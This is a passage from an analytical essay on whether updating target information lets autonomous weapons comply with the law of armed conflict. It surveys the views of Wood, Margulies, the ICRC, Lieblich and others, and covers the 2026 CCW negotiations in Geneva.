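The philosopher Nathan Wood gives the fullest recent defence of this view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He argues that the rule of distinction obliges the people who attack to direct their attacks at military objectives, and that critics are wrong to read it as requiring the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. An artillery shell cannot do this, and nobody concludes that artillery is unlawful. A weapon's poor discrimination therefore limits where people may use it.

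Wood gives the example of anti-tank weapons that search for the sound or ground vibration of heavy vehicles. A bulldozer can produce much the same readings, so the weapon may strike one if civilian bulldozers are working nearby. In Wood's view, this does not settle whether the attack is unlawful. The commander has to consider how important it is to destroy the enemy's armour, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and whether the risk to civilians is excessive. The same weapon raises hardly any difficulty in empty country.

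The ICRC is stricter. As the troop carrier example showed, it treats an attack as indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. Wood would weigh the risk to those vehicles, whereas the ICRC would rule out the attack before any weighing. A profile that still catches some bulldozers after engineers have updated it as well as they can might therefore be acceptable on Wood's view but not on the ICRC's.

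Wood is also not much concerned about unpredictability. Machine learning may make a weapon's behaviour probabilistic, but in Wood's view commanders need only ask whether it is predictable enough for a given mission. They should know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and in which situations its weaknesses would endanger civilians. Wood would ask these questions for each system, but asking them for each version of each system, in each place, would be more accurate, since retraining can change all the answers.

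### Margulies's dynamic diligence

Commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that this doctrine, known as command responsibility, would let commanders escape liability in most cases involving autonomous weapons. Margulies's 2017 chapter offers a remedy, a standard of care he calls dynamic diligence, which has three elements:

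- Commanders must frequently reassess whether the weapon is complying with the law.
- They must keep limits on its operation adjustable and change them in light of what they learn.
- They must maintain a workable interface between people and the machine, so that people can understand what it is doing and correct it.

Under this standard, a commander cannot escape blame by citing the weapon's original approval. A commander who ignored six months of reports about mistaken matches would be at fault for ignoring them, even if the next mistake took a form nobody had predicted.

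Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, applies similar thinking to software that attacks or defends computer networks without prior human approval. He groups the necessary precautions under four headings. Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's networks in advance, because there will be no time once an attack begins. Coordination means checking the software's output with other methods or sensors. Repairs are patches that undo damage to bystanders' networks. Review means studying how the software has performed in the field and retraining it where it went wrong.

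Three of these carry over fairly easily to weapons that strike physical objects, but repairs do not. A patch can restore a network in a neutral country but not a burned bus, so physical weapons depend more on what people do beforehand.

A medical example in the 2020 article shows that review can work but is difficult. Designers trained a system to rank pneumonia patients by urgency, and it classed those who also had asthma as low risk. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the system had learned from the good results of that prompt treatment. Researchers found the error only by comparing the system's outputs with its inputs, and could then correct it with further data. But Margulies concedes that predicting all such gaps in advance is difficult, if not impossible. Hospitals also keep records of what happened to their patients, which armed forces often can't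 do for the people and vehicles they strike.

He wants the reviewers to be independent of the chain of command and to have access to civilian engineers, since an investigator who does not understand the software can't find out why it failed. He argues that a state that takes the precautions he describes in an armed conflict would comply with the rule on precautions in attack. He acknowledges that much of his scheme describes what the law should become. Even as a proposal, his conclusion about compliance looks too generous for physical weapons, because a force could have a model review process and still launch a particular attack carelessly.

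Roff (2022) doubts that a commander could ever meet a "should have known" standard for AI systems that perform several tasks within a mission. Roff would replace it with a test of reasonableness and place more responsibility on the officials who buy and review the weapons. The two positions are closer than they seem. Roff also expects armed forces to educate and train their commanders to act reasonably, and dynamic diligence requires commanders to follow a process, which they can do without foreseeing every result. Roff's point about procurement is still a useful correction, because a commander in the field can't reassess a weapon whose designers gave it no means of recording what it struck.

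Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would work with a weapon in trials and simulations, then authorise its future actions in a similar document. In simulation, engineers would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up one that spends weeks at sea doing almost nothing. Devitt offers this as a method and does not specify its legal content. The comparison suits updating quite well, since patients can revise their directives while still competent, and an old directive may not fit an illness the patient did not foresee.

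### Sassòli on military plans

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in a 2014 article that autonomous weapons could in principle improve respect for the law. A machine does not feel fear or hatred, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to save his own life. But he argued that people would have to constantly update the weapon on changing plans and operations for it to assess proportionality, because the military advantage of destroying something depends on the attacker's plans.

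Suppose an army plans to advance across a river on Thursday. On Monday, destroying an enemy fuel depot on the far bank might bring a considerable advantage, because it would slow the defenders. On Tuesday the general cancels the crossing. Nothing that the weapon's sensors could detect has changed. The depot is still a military objective, and the same number of civilians live beside it. But destroying it now brings a smaller advantage, so an expected loss of civilian life that was proportionate on Monday may be excessive on Tuesday.

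Sassòli's condition therefore requires updates about the attacker's own plans as well as the enemy's equipment. Intelligence analysts may not know that the crossing was cancelled, so headquarters has to tell whoever controls the weapon. Storing war plans in the munition itself is risky, because it may land unexploded in enemy hands. A planner can instead turn the plan into limits on the weapon's use, for instance by removing the depot's district from the permitted area. To update weapons already in the air, the planner needs a communications link to them and must know which ones still rely on Monday's assessment.

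### The United States at the Geneva talks

The United States put a version of this view to the UN expert group in a 2017 working paper. It argued that the rules on attacks impose duties on persons, and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if the weapon can select and engage targets. This is close to Wood's argument. In a 2018 paper, the United States described humanitarian benefits that autonomy might bring, including munitions that disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and more accurate identification of targets.

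Other governments hold similar views. According to the law review article *Autonomous Weapons*, most major military powers oppose new international regulation, consider existing law sufficient, and point to possible humanitarian benefits. They do not deny that people remain answerable. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts that in 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed that human responsibility for decisions to use force "must be retained".

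The benefits are plausible, but they depend on maintenance. Automatic identification is more accurate than a tired gunner only if the stored descriptions are good, and a self-disabling munition can still strike civilians before it disables itself. American policy also covers building these weapons more fully than using them. In a monograph for the US military, Deveraux (2026) identifies this gap in the department's policy and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability to fill it. Under such rules, people would shape the parameters of each mission, and a commander would apply much of what has been learned from updating at that stage.

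Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suggests that autonomous weapons could be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the law even if people strictly followed its rules when using them. This objection is not about mistaken targets, so better target information would not answer it.

### The argument as four premises

No single writer sets out the case for updating in quite this form, but it comes to something like the following:

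1. Many military objects keep their legal status for long periods, so a description of them stays legally sound between updates.
2. The law requires feasible care, and people can take feasible care without achieving perfect results.
3. Human attackers also rely on lists and descriptions that other people prepared.
4. Engineers can send one correction to every weapon, while soldiers have to learn the same lesson one by one.

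If these premises are all true, a force that diligently updates its information about targets can use autonomous weapons at least as lawfully as it uses soldiers and ordinary munitions. Each premise is partly true but weaker than it looks in a list.

### How long military status lasts

Wood points out that most autonomous weapons now in use or under development attack equipment. Nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, and a missile flying at a ship can only be hostile. In a war between regular armies, he argues, recognising a tank or a fighter aircraft is most of what distinction requires. An analyst who adds a new warship to a library need not worry that it will soon become a civilian ship.

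Wood's own footnotes contain the best evidence against extending this very far. Because of shortages, Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply, assaults and evacuating the wounded. The same van could carry an assault team in the morning and casualties in the afternoon. Even a warship can suddenly gain protection, because its crew can surrender by lowering the flag, which a weapon that homes on radar signals can't detect.

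Wood replies that armies which regularly use civilian vehicles have a duty to mark them, and that anyone who surrenders must make the intention clear. The reply about surrender is fair, and some machines can already recognise gestures such as raised hands, but it helps only where the weapon has a suitable sensor. The reply about marking is less persuasive, because civilians who drive similar vans do not lose their protection when the enemy fails to mark its own. It is safer to leave vans out of the profile and attack only objects that are military by nature, which saves the premise by limiting it to fewer targets.

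### Feasible care and known mistakes

Courts and military lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood traces this principle, the Rendulic rule, to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. It supports the claim that the law does not require perfection. Commanders also have a duty to verify targets, so they can't use the rule to excuse ignorance that results from never investigating their strikes.

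A harder objection concerns mistakes that the attacker expects, and Wood answers it with a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside and an office block next door. The target is so valuable that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well but weapons only moderately well. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians.

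The bomb kills more people, but the drone picks out individual cleaners and shoots them. Wood says this does not breach the rule against targeting civilians, because the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who launches it is attacking a command centre, just as the person who drops the bomb is. Since the drone kills fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the attacker must use it if both weapons would achieve the aim.

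This is persuasive as a comparison between those two weapons, but it depends on a human having chosen a single building to attack. A Harpy-like weapon that searches a wide area for vehicles has no command centre as its target. If it strikes a school bus, the commander can't so easily describe the bus as incidental damage in an attack on something else, because the weapon may have found nothing else there to attack. Wood could say that the attack was on enemy armour in the region, but that seems too broad to be the treaty's "specific military objective".

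The case also leaves out updating, which would change the result. If the attacker knows that the drone confuses mops with rifles, engineers may be able to retrain it. If they can do so before the attack without losing the military advantage, the attacker's duty to minimise civilian harm counts against launching the old version. Margulies reasons similarly about cyber operations. If a state can gain the same benefit and halve the harm to civilians by taking a feasible precaution, the avoidable half is excessive. A good updating process therefore makes compliance easier, but it also raises the level of care the law requires, because more corrections become feasible. A force that can retrain its drones in two days has a weaker excuse for an old error than one that needs six months.

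### Human attackers and their lists

Artillery crews fire at coordinates that someone else supplied, and a pilot may bomb a building because it is on an approved list, without ever seeing who is inside. Heller (2023) argues, with good reason, that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human. Wood gives the example of a fast aircraft that strafes a trench repeatedly. Its pilot has virtually no chance of seeing that earlier passes left wounded soldiers who are no longer lawful targets. An infantryman clearing the same trench could see and hear them, so the law requires more of him.

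People bring knowledge to a target list that is not written on it. A pilot whose list describes a barracks may hesitate at the sight of a playground, even though nobody told her to look for one. Margulies observes that a child can recognise an upside-down photograph of a lion, while turning an image can make a trained network misidentify it. Researchers have also made networks read a stop sign as a yield sign by adding a few white specks that a driver would ignore. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another. Its confidence score then gives nobody a reason to hesitate.

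Defenders of updating can answer that each weapon should be compared with the people who would otherwise carry out the same attack. Replacing a distant gun crew that never sees its target removes very little human judgement, while replacing a soldier at a checkpoint removes much more. Defenders should therefore acknowledge that the premise holds best for attacks in which people already could not see the target.

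### One correction for every weapon

Engineers who find a mistake in a target profile can correct the file and distribute it, whereas an army that finds a mistake in its soldiers' training has to retrain them, and some will forget or misunderstand. The ability to correct a file is a real advantage with no close human equivalent, even though some weapons will already be in flight and some units will load the new file late.

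One wrong correction also reaches every weapon. Suppose 500 gun crews learn to recognise a new enemy vehicle, and each crew independently has a 2 per cent chance of learning it wrongly. About ten crews will get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. Now suppose 500 weapons share one updated profile, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing the same error. Usually none of the weapons has the error, but one time in fifty they all do. The average is ten in both cases, so a commander who thinks only about average accuracy will miss the risk of all 500 weapons having the error at once.

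Enemies can make that outcome more likely. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists data poisoning, or corrupting the data a system learns from, among the ways an opponent might exploit reliance on autonomy. An enemy gains little by misleading one soldier, but false data that ends up in a shared profile would affect the whole stock of weapons.

The defenders' best reply is what Margulies calls coordination, which here would mean testing each update with methods that do not share the same weakness. He cites the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after a single sensor exaggerated the risk of a stall and triggered a plunge. Additional sensors would have shown that the information was ambiguous. But two networks trained on the same mislabelled photographs will probably make the same errors, so the check has to include the data and the people who labelled it.

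Armed forces can also release an update in stages, first to a few closely supervised weapons and then to the rest. If the new profile misidentifies buses as troop carriers, the supervisors may notice while only a few weapons carry it. But the other weapons keep the old profile for longer. If the old profile is dangerous, for example because it still lists vehicles that the enemy has sold to farmers, the commander may have to stop using those weapons until the correction is ready.

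## The view that updating works only within fixed limits

Updating improves what people know when they launch a weapon, but the facts can still change afterwards. The ICRC proposes limiting how much can change before the weapon strikes. It would allow autonomous weapons against certain objects, for a short time and in places without civilians, and it wants a treaty to rule out other uses. The ICRC writes little about updating directly, but its argument helps explain when a target profile that was right at launch is still reliable hours later.

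### Judging every strike in advance

As the ICRC points out, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. A person must still judge whether each strike is lawful, and the ICRC wants that judgement made by the time the weapon is activated, because any later judgement would be left to the machine.

The ICRC supports this timing by citing the law on mines. A 1996 protocol applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it. Sari disagrees with the ICRC.

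A user who makes the judgement before the target is known has to judge every strike that could follow. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to spend three hours searching a valley for armoured personnel carriers. She has to ask which other vehicles there could match the profile, who will be using the road later that afternoon, and whether the carriers might move next to a clinic. She also has to ask whether destroying them would still bring an advantage if the enemy began to withdraw.

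The ICRC asks a commander to allow for changes that are reasonably foreseeable, so she isn't at fault for an event nobody could have expected. But if she activates the weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate. She must also know how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors. If engineers retrain the weapon's network and she hasn't heard what changed, she may be unable to make the judgement the law requires, however good the new version is.

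The demand that every possible strike be lawful makes more sense if it means that the user needs good grounds for thinking that each kind of strike the weapon might make would be lawful. No weapon could meet the demand taken literally, because any weapon can malfunction. Nobody expects an artillery officer to guarantee that no shell will fall short.

Even that is a lot of work, because the number of cases to consider grows with the kinds of object in the profile, the hours of operation and the size of the area. A staff might manage it for three hours in one valley, but no staff could do it for a week across a province. The ICRC concludes that the judgement is possible only under strict limits that keep the number of outcomes small enough for a person to think through.

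### What each limit prevents

The ICRC would limit the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of strikes and the situations in which people use the weapon. It would also require that people can intervene. It proposes no figures for the limits.

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature prevents strikes on objects whose status has changed since the weapon was activated. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that stops carrying soldiers before the weapon strikes it. No update before launch could have prevented that strike, because the information was correct at the time.

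The same restriction makes mistaken matches less likely. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon programmed to detect the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one programmed to detect utility trucks the enemy has taken over may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. For objects like these trucks, the ICRC rejects any blanket classification in advance. It quotes a study group of the International Law Association, which warned that this would "negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

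The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower with objects that are military by nature. Some armies build their ambulances, which the law protects, on the same chassis as their armoured personnel carriers, so someone still has to check what else matches the shape in the target profile.

Limiting how long a weapon can operate keeps the last update recent. If the limit is twenty minutes, the newest information about the area ages by at most twenty minutes between activation and the strike. Over nine hours, a road that was empty at launch can fill with people going home from work, and the battle that made the target worth destroying can end.

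The size of the area determines how much the user has to know. A search circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers a hundred times as much ground as one with a radius of 5 kilometres. An analyst might be able to find out what vehicles are kept at every farm and depot in the smaller circle and tell the commander. In the larger one, she would have to rely on general assumptions about what people in the region drive.

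Limiting the number of strikes reduces how often a single mistake can be repeated. If buses also match the profile for troop carriers, a munition with one warhead can hit one bus, but a swarm of forty munitions might hit several before anyone learns of the error. With fewer strikes, people have a chance to examine the results and correct the profile before the next launch.

This limit also makes proportionality easier to judge. The ICRC normally weighs the military advantage of each strike separately. It makes an exception for strikes that belong to one attack with defined limits, such as strikes on several radars that together disable an air-defence system. The more strikes a weapon can make, the harder it is for the user to say in advance what each one would achieve. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts certain munitions from its ban only if, among other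 conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each of these detects and engages a single target object.

Excluding civilians addresses harm to bystanders when the weapon has found the right target. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but a strike on it may be disproportionate if it is parked outside a clinic, and a better profile of the tank will not reveal the clinic. In cities, a strike can also cause indirect harm, for example by cutting the electricity that pumps a district's water. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent. This is probably the strictest of its limits, since it would rule out nearly all use in towns.

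Of these limits, only the ability to intervene lets people use information that arrives after activation. Where nobody can intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. A 1907 convention on naval mines already required certain mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

In the ICRC's view, timers that disable the weapon and similar technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, and an attacker cannot satisfy it by arguing that the weapon is too fast for anyone to stop. If the attacker could feasibly use a slower weapon that allowed a person to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it.

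A tight limit in one respect can partly make up for a loose one in another. A Phalanx gun on a warship in mid-ocean may be switched on for days, but it fires at missiles, has a short range, and has a crew beside it who can turn it off. The long duration matters less because little around the ship could change. The Harpy is harder to classify, because the radars it attacks are military by nature but it can search for hours. Whether the ICRC's limits would permit a particular launch depends on the size of the search area, who lives there, and what happens if the user needs to call it off. Because the limits don't include figures, two careful lawyers could disagree about the same mission.

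### Weapons that target people

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who is firing is a lawful target, but the law protects him as soon as he is hit and falls unconscious. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it and shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, states including Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France regard it as surrender.

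Nobody could update a weapon fast enough to keep up with such changes, and no profile could list every sign that someone is wounded or giving up. Software that recognises raised hands would cover only one of these signs. The ICRC adds that large numbers of weapons unable to spare such people might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on denying quarter. A distant artillery crew can't see a surrender either, but it chooses when and where to fire.

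Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office has warned that without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of such weapons. The law on mines already makes the distinction the ICRC and the campaigners want. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but anti-vehicle mines remain lawful under restrictions.

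### The text of September 2026

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the group adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. The text is not a treaty, and the group left open what kind of instrument it might become.

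The definition covers weapons like the Harpy. Earlier drafts excluded systems whose users determine a specific target or group of targets, which might have let a state argue that "all hostile radars" was such a group. A United Nations transcript from the last day of talks records how the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, ruled out this argument. A specific group means one that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. If the users specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the definition applies.

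The Chair also explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The text could therefore cover a bomb like the SPICE-250 if the bomb can search for a class of targets by itself, even if pilots usually assign it a particular target.

According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch presented the text to states the following week, saying that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law and specifies how people exercise them. The text also includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

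The part on control and judgement covers limits of use. In the version that states debated during the final week, users had to be able to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation. The Chair's summary doesn't list these limits individually, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) doesn't mention them among the deletions it criticises, so they probably survived in some form.

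States also seem to have kept a provision on changes to a weapon's mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to keep the draft's assurances that only a human could make certain changes. On the last day, Türkiye said for the record that it understands the relevant subparagraph to still allow a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. This fits the idea of a human in the updating loop quite well, since the weapon can act alone only on terms that people set.

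The ICRC wanted more specific limits. Its August working paper called for a clause restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The Chair's December 2025 draft contained this restriction, but it was gone by July. In the final week, the ICRC's delegate asked states to restore both the restriction and a reference to the number of engagements, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). No public account of the adopted text reports that either request succeeded. Without the restriction, a user could satisfy the text by limiting a weapon to "lorries", which is a type of target but a very poor guide to what anyone may lawfully attack.

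The working paper also proposed a prohibition on weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or use target profiles that represent people. The adopted text contains no such prohibition, which campaigners consider a major omission, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The ICRC did not propose adding its limit on the presence of civilians, although that limit would do the most to protect bystanders.

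Late changes also removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The loss of traceability matters for updating. A state can still require its forces to record which version of a profile each weapon carried, but if it doesn't, other states have no wording in the text to cite.

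Some governments also qualified their consent. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, even where it uses the word "must", and that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. On this reading, the limits describe good practice that states may already have to follow in some circumstances.

### The two-year mandate of November 2026

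The next decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

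The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group could recommend a binding protocol, but states did not commit to one. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

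Around 100 countries had supported binding rules fairly quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's consensus rule lets a single state block a decision. The UN General Assembly has no such rule, and in October, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations.

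The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. A state can write the ICRC's limits into its own orders and procurement contracts, but until at least 2028 no treaty will require its opponents to do the same.

### Lawful attacks that the limits would exclude

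The United States has argued that existing law doesn't require fixed standards of human control and that such standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control. A similar objection applies to the ICRC's limits, which would prevent some lawful and useful attacks.

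Suppose a drone crew watches enemy soldiers board six requisitioned lorries in a desert, with nobody else within thirty kilometres. The commander sends an autonomous weapon to search one valley for ten minutes and attack any lorries there. The lorries are military objectives by use, and an artillery crew could lawfully fire at them. The ICRC's restriction would still forbid the autonomous attack, because a lorry isn't military by nature.

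The commander could use a different weapon that lets a person pick out the lorries, since the limits apply only to autonomous weapons. But this answer is weaker if the enemy is jamming the link to remotely operated drones and the lorries are out of artillery range, because autonomous weapons are most useful in those conditions.

The restriction to objects military by nature is a simple test of whether an object's status will stay the same until the strike. In the desert case, the short search provides much the same assurance. A treaty could in theory allow any target whose status is stable enough for the time and place. Commanders would then have to decide what counts as stable enough, often in a hurry, and other governments would struggle to tell whether they had decided honestly. A list of objects such as tanks, warships and military radars is cruder but much easier to apply.

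The ICRC's main reply is that armed forces already keep most of their autonomous weapons within similar limits, so a treaty would largely confirm what they do now. At Geneva, the ICRC's delegate added that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some required only that a user be able to take an action, not that the user take it every time.

The reply is convincing that forces can work within the limits, since they have operated useful weapons that way for decades, but less convincing that attacks outside the limits are unlawful. Armed forces may have kept to missiles and radars only because older sensors couldn't recognise much else. The ICRC also gives two accounts of the legal position. Its position paper argues that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to adopt many of the limits, while its August paper describes some of its proposals as additional to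 existing law. Where a limit goes further than the law, the ICRC has to show that the protection is worth the lawful attacks an army would give up, which isn't necessary for a limit that only restates the law.

Air defence is the hardest case for the limit on civilians. Read literally, the limit would stop an army from using an automatic system to shoot down rockets aimed at a town, because the civilians the system protects are there. A treaty would need either an exception for such cases or a definition of the situation of use based on where the interceptions happen and where the debris falls.

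In Geneva, Singapore's delegate cited air defence in objecting to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. The delegate argued that incoming threats can arrive within seconds. People may indeed have too little time to act on each interception, but an operator can have useful control without approving or stopping every shot. She can switch the system off when an airliner is about to enter its area and switch it on again afterwards. The ICRC's delegate said in the same debate that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the particular attack.

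The evidence from practice will also weaken as practice changes. The ICRC reports that armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, which is why it wants a treaty soon. It contrasts blinding laser weapons with landmines. States banned the lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them, and full compliance was possible because no army had to give any up. States agreed on restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, after the mines were already in wide use. Most states decided that this wasn't enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, but some military powers still refuse to give them up before their potential enemies do.

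## The view that every target must be judged afresh

Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates make it more likely that whatever triggers it will be a lawful target, but nobody looks at the particular object before the weapon strikes it. Some lawyers hold that the law requires a fresh judgement about each object. If they are right, updating what people know about targets isn't enough, because an update covers a kind of object, such as a model of missile launcher, rather than the particular vehicle the weapon is about to strike.

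These lawyers disagree about who must make the judgement. The strictest say it must be a person, which leaves almost no room for autonomous weapons. Sari says the weapon itself may sometimes complete the judgement.

### Discretion until the last moment

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They base their argument on administrative law, the rules on how officials may use power over individuals. Lieblich (2016) explained the reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva.

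An official who grants licences must not decide every case in advance and refuse to look at individual applications. Lieblich's reasons are that people deserve to have their own case considered, and that officials, who can't foresee every situation, decide better if they can keep adjusting. He argues that a state at war also exercises executive power over individuals, including foreign civilians, and owes them at least a minimum of the same treatment. He therefore reads the duty of constant care in Article 57 as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger, whereas whoever activates an autonomous weapon has fixed the decision beforehand.

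Schmitt and Thurnher argued that programmers and commanders still exercise discretion, but earlier. Lieblich replies that exercising it earlier is the problem. He adds that a commander who can't predict what the weapon will do hasn't really decided the outcome, while a weapon she can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. The second claim is weak. A Phalanx gun in mid-ocean is simple and predictable, and its use there is lawful because the surroundings are simple too.

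Administrative law also allows fixed rules more readily than the argument implies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a case that Lieblich cites, a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, including the many gas cylinders that a company had bought at about £20 each. The judges upheld the rule because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A target profile that analysts revise every week somewhat resembles such a policy, but the driver of a civilian lorry that matches the profile cannot ask anyone for an exception.

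The comparison with officials also fits less well when two regular armies are shooting at each other's radars. Lieblich based it on his observation that in most modern conflicts a strong state fights armed groups in weak or failing states, where the attacker is often the only party able to protect civilians. He does extend a core of the duty to enemy soldiers, since somebody has to notice when a soldier is out of the fight, so part of the duty would remain even with no civilians nearby. For a weapon that attacks equipment, that part matters mainly for the crews operating it.

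### Functions reserved for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, begin by identifying three purposes of human control. A person must act as a fail-safe to prevent breaches of the law. Control must make it possible to hold somebody to account. It must also ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

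They then adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at planning or activation, and nobody intervenes.

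Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the general rule and allow less control only where states had agreed on an exception. They would accept human approval of targets that planners already know about, and a human override for systems like the Phalanx that defend ships, bases or vehicles with people in them. They would never accept the fifth level, and they count loitering as a reason to demand more control. A Harpy in ordinary use is at the fifth level, so they would exclude it no matter how up to date its signal library was.

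Updating can serve accountability fairly well if armed forces keep good records. It is a poor fail-safe, because the analyst who revised the library last week can't see the bus passing the radar now. The scale goes further than existing law, though. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose it as the content of a new treaty, and Article 57 contains nothing so detailed.

### Technical premises from 2016 and 2019

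Both arguments rely partly on what machines could do at the time. Lieblich described weapons that run on pre-programmed algorithms, and he said his conclusion holds as long as machines lack anything like human metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that matching a competent soldier at distinction would require solving many profound research problems. They added that deep learning systems make strange mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

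These descriptions still fit the Harpy, which compares signals with a list, but not the most capable AI systems, which can reason at length about cases nobody programmed them for and can check and correct their own answers. Whether that amounts to discretion is a philosophical question, but the objection that "the machine only follows its program" is no longer decisive, as it was in 2016. A better technical objection today is that, as Sari points out, a deployed weapon carries far less processing power than a headquarters and has access to far less intelligence. What the best models can do in a data centre is therefore little evidence of what a small munition can do over a battlefield.

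Shany and Shereshevsky concede that critics who rely on technical shortcomings can't rule out that AI will one day comply with the law. Their own objection would apply even then. In *Programmed to Obey*, they argue that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and that the human ability to go beyond the letter of the rules is central to how the law restrains war. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon gives up the chance to show mercy in a particular case.

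### The four parts of verification

Much of the judgement about a target takes place long before anyone fires. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) interviewed or talked with more than fifty military practitioners and observed exercises and targeting courses. She describes targeting as a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives, and suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. Anyone who looks for human control only at the moment of firing will miss most of it. But Ekelhof also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people caught up in daily detail can slip into "blind target servicing", so a long process doesn't guarantee that the people in it exercise judgement.

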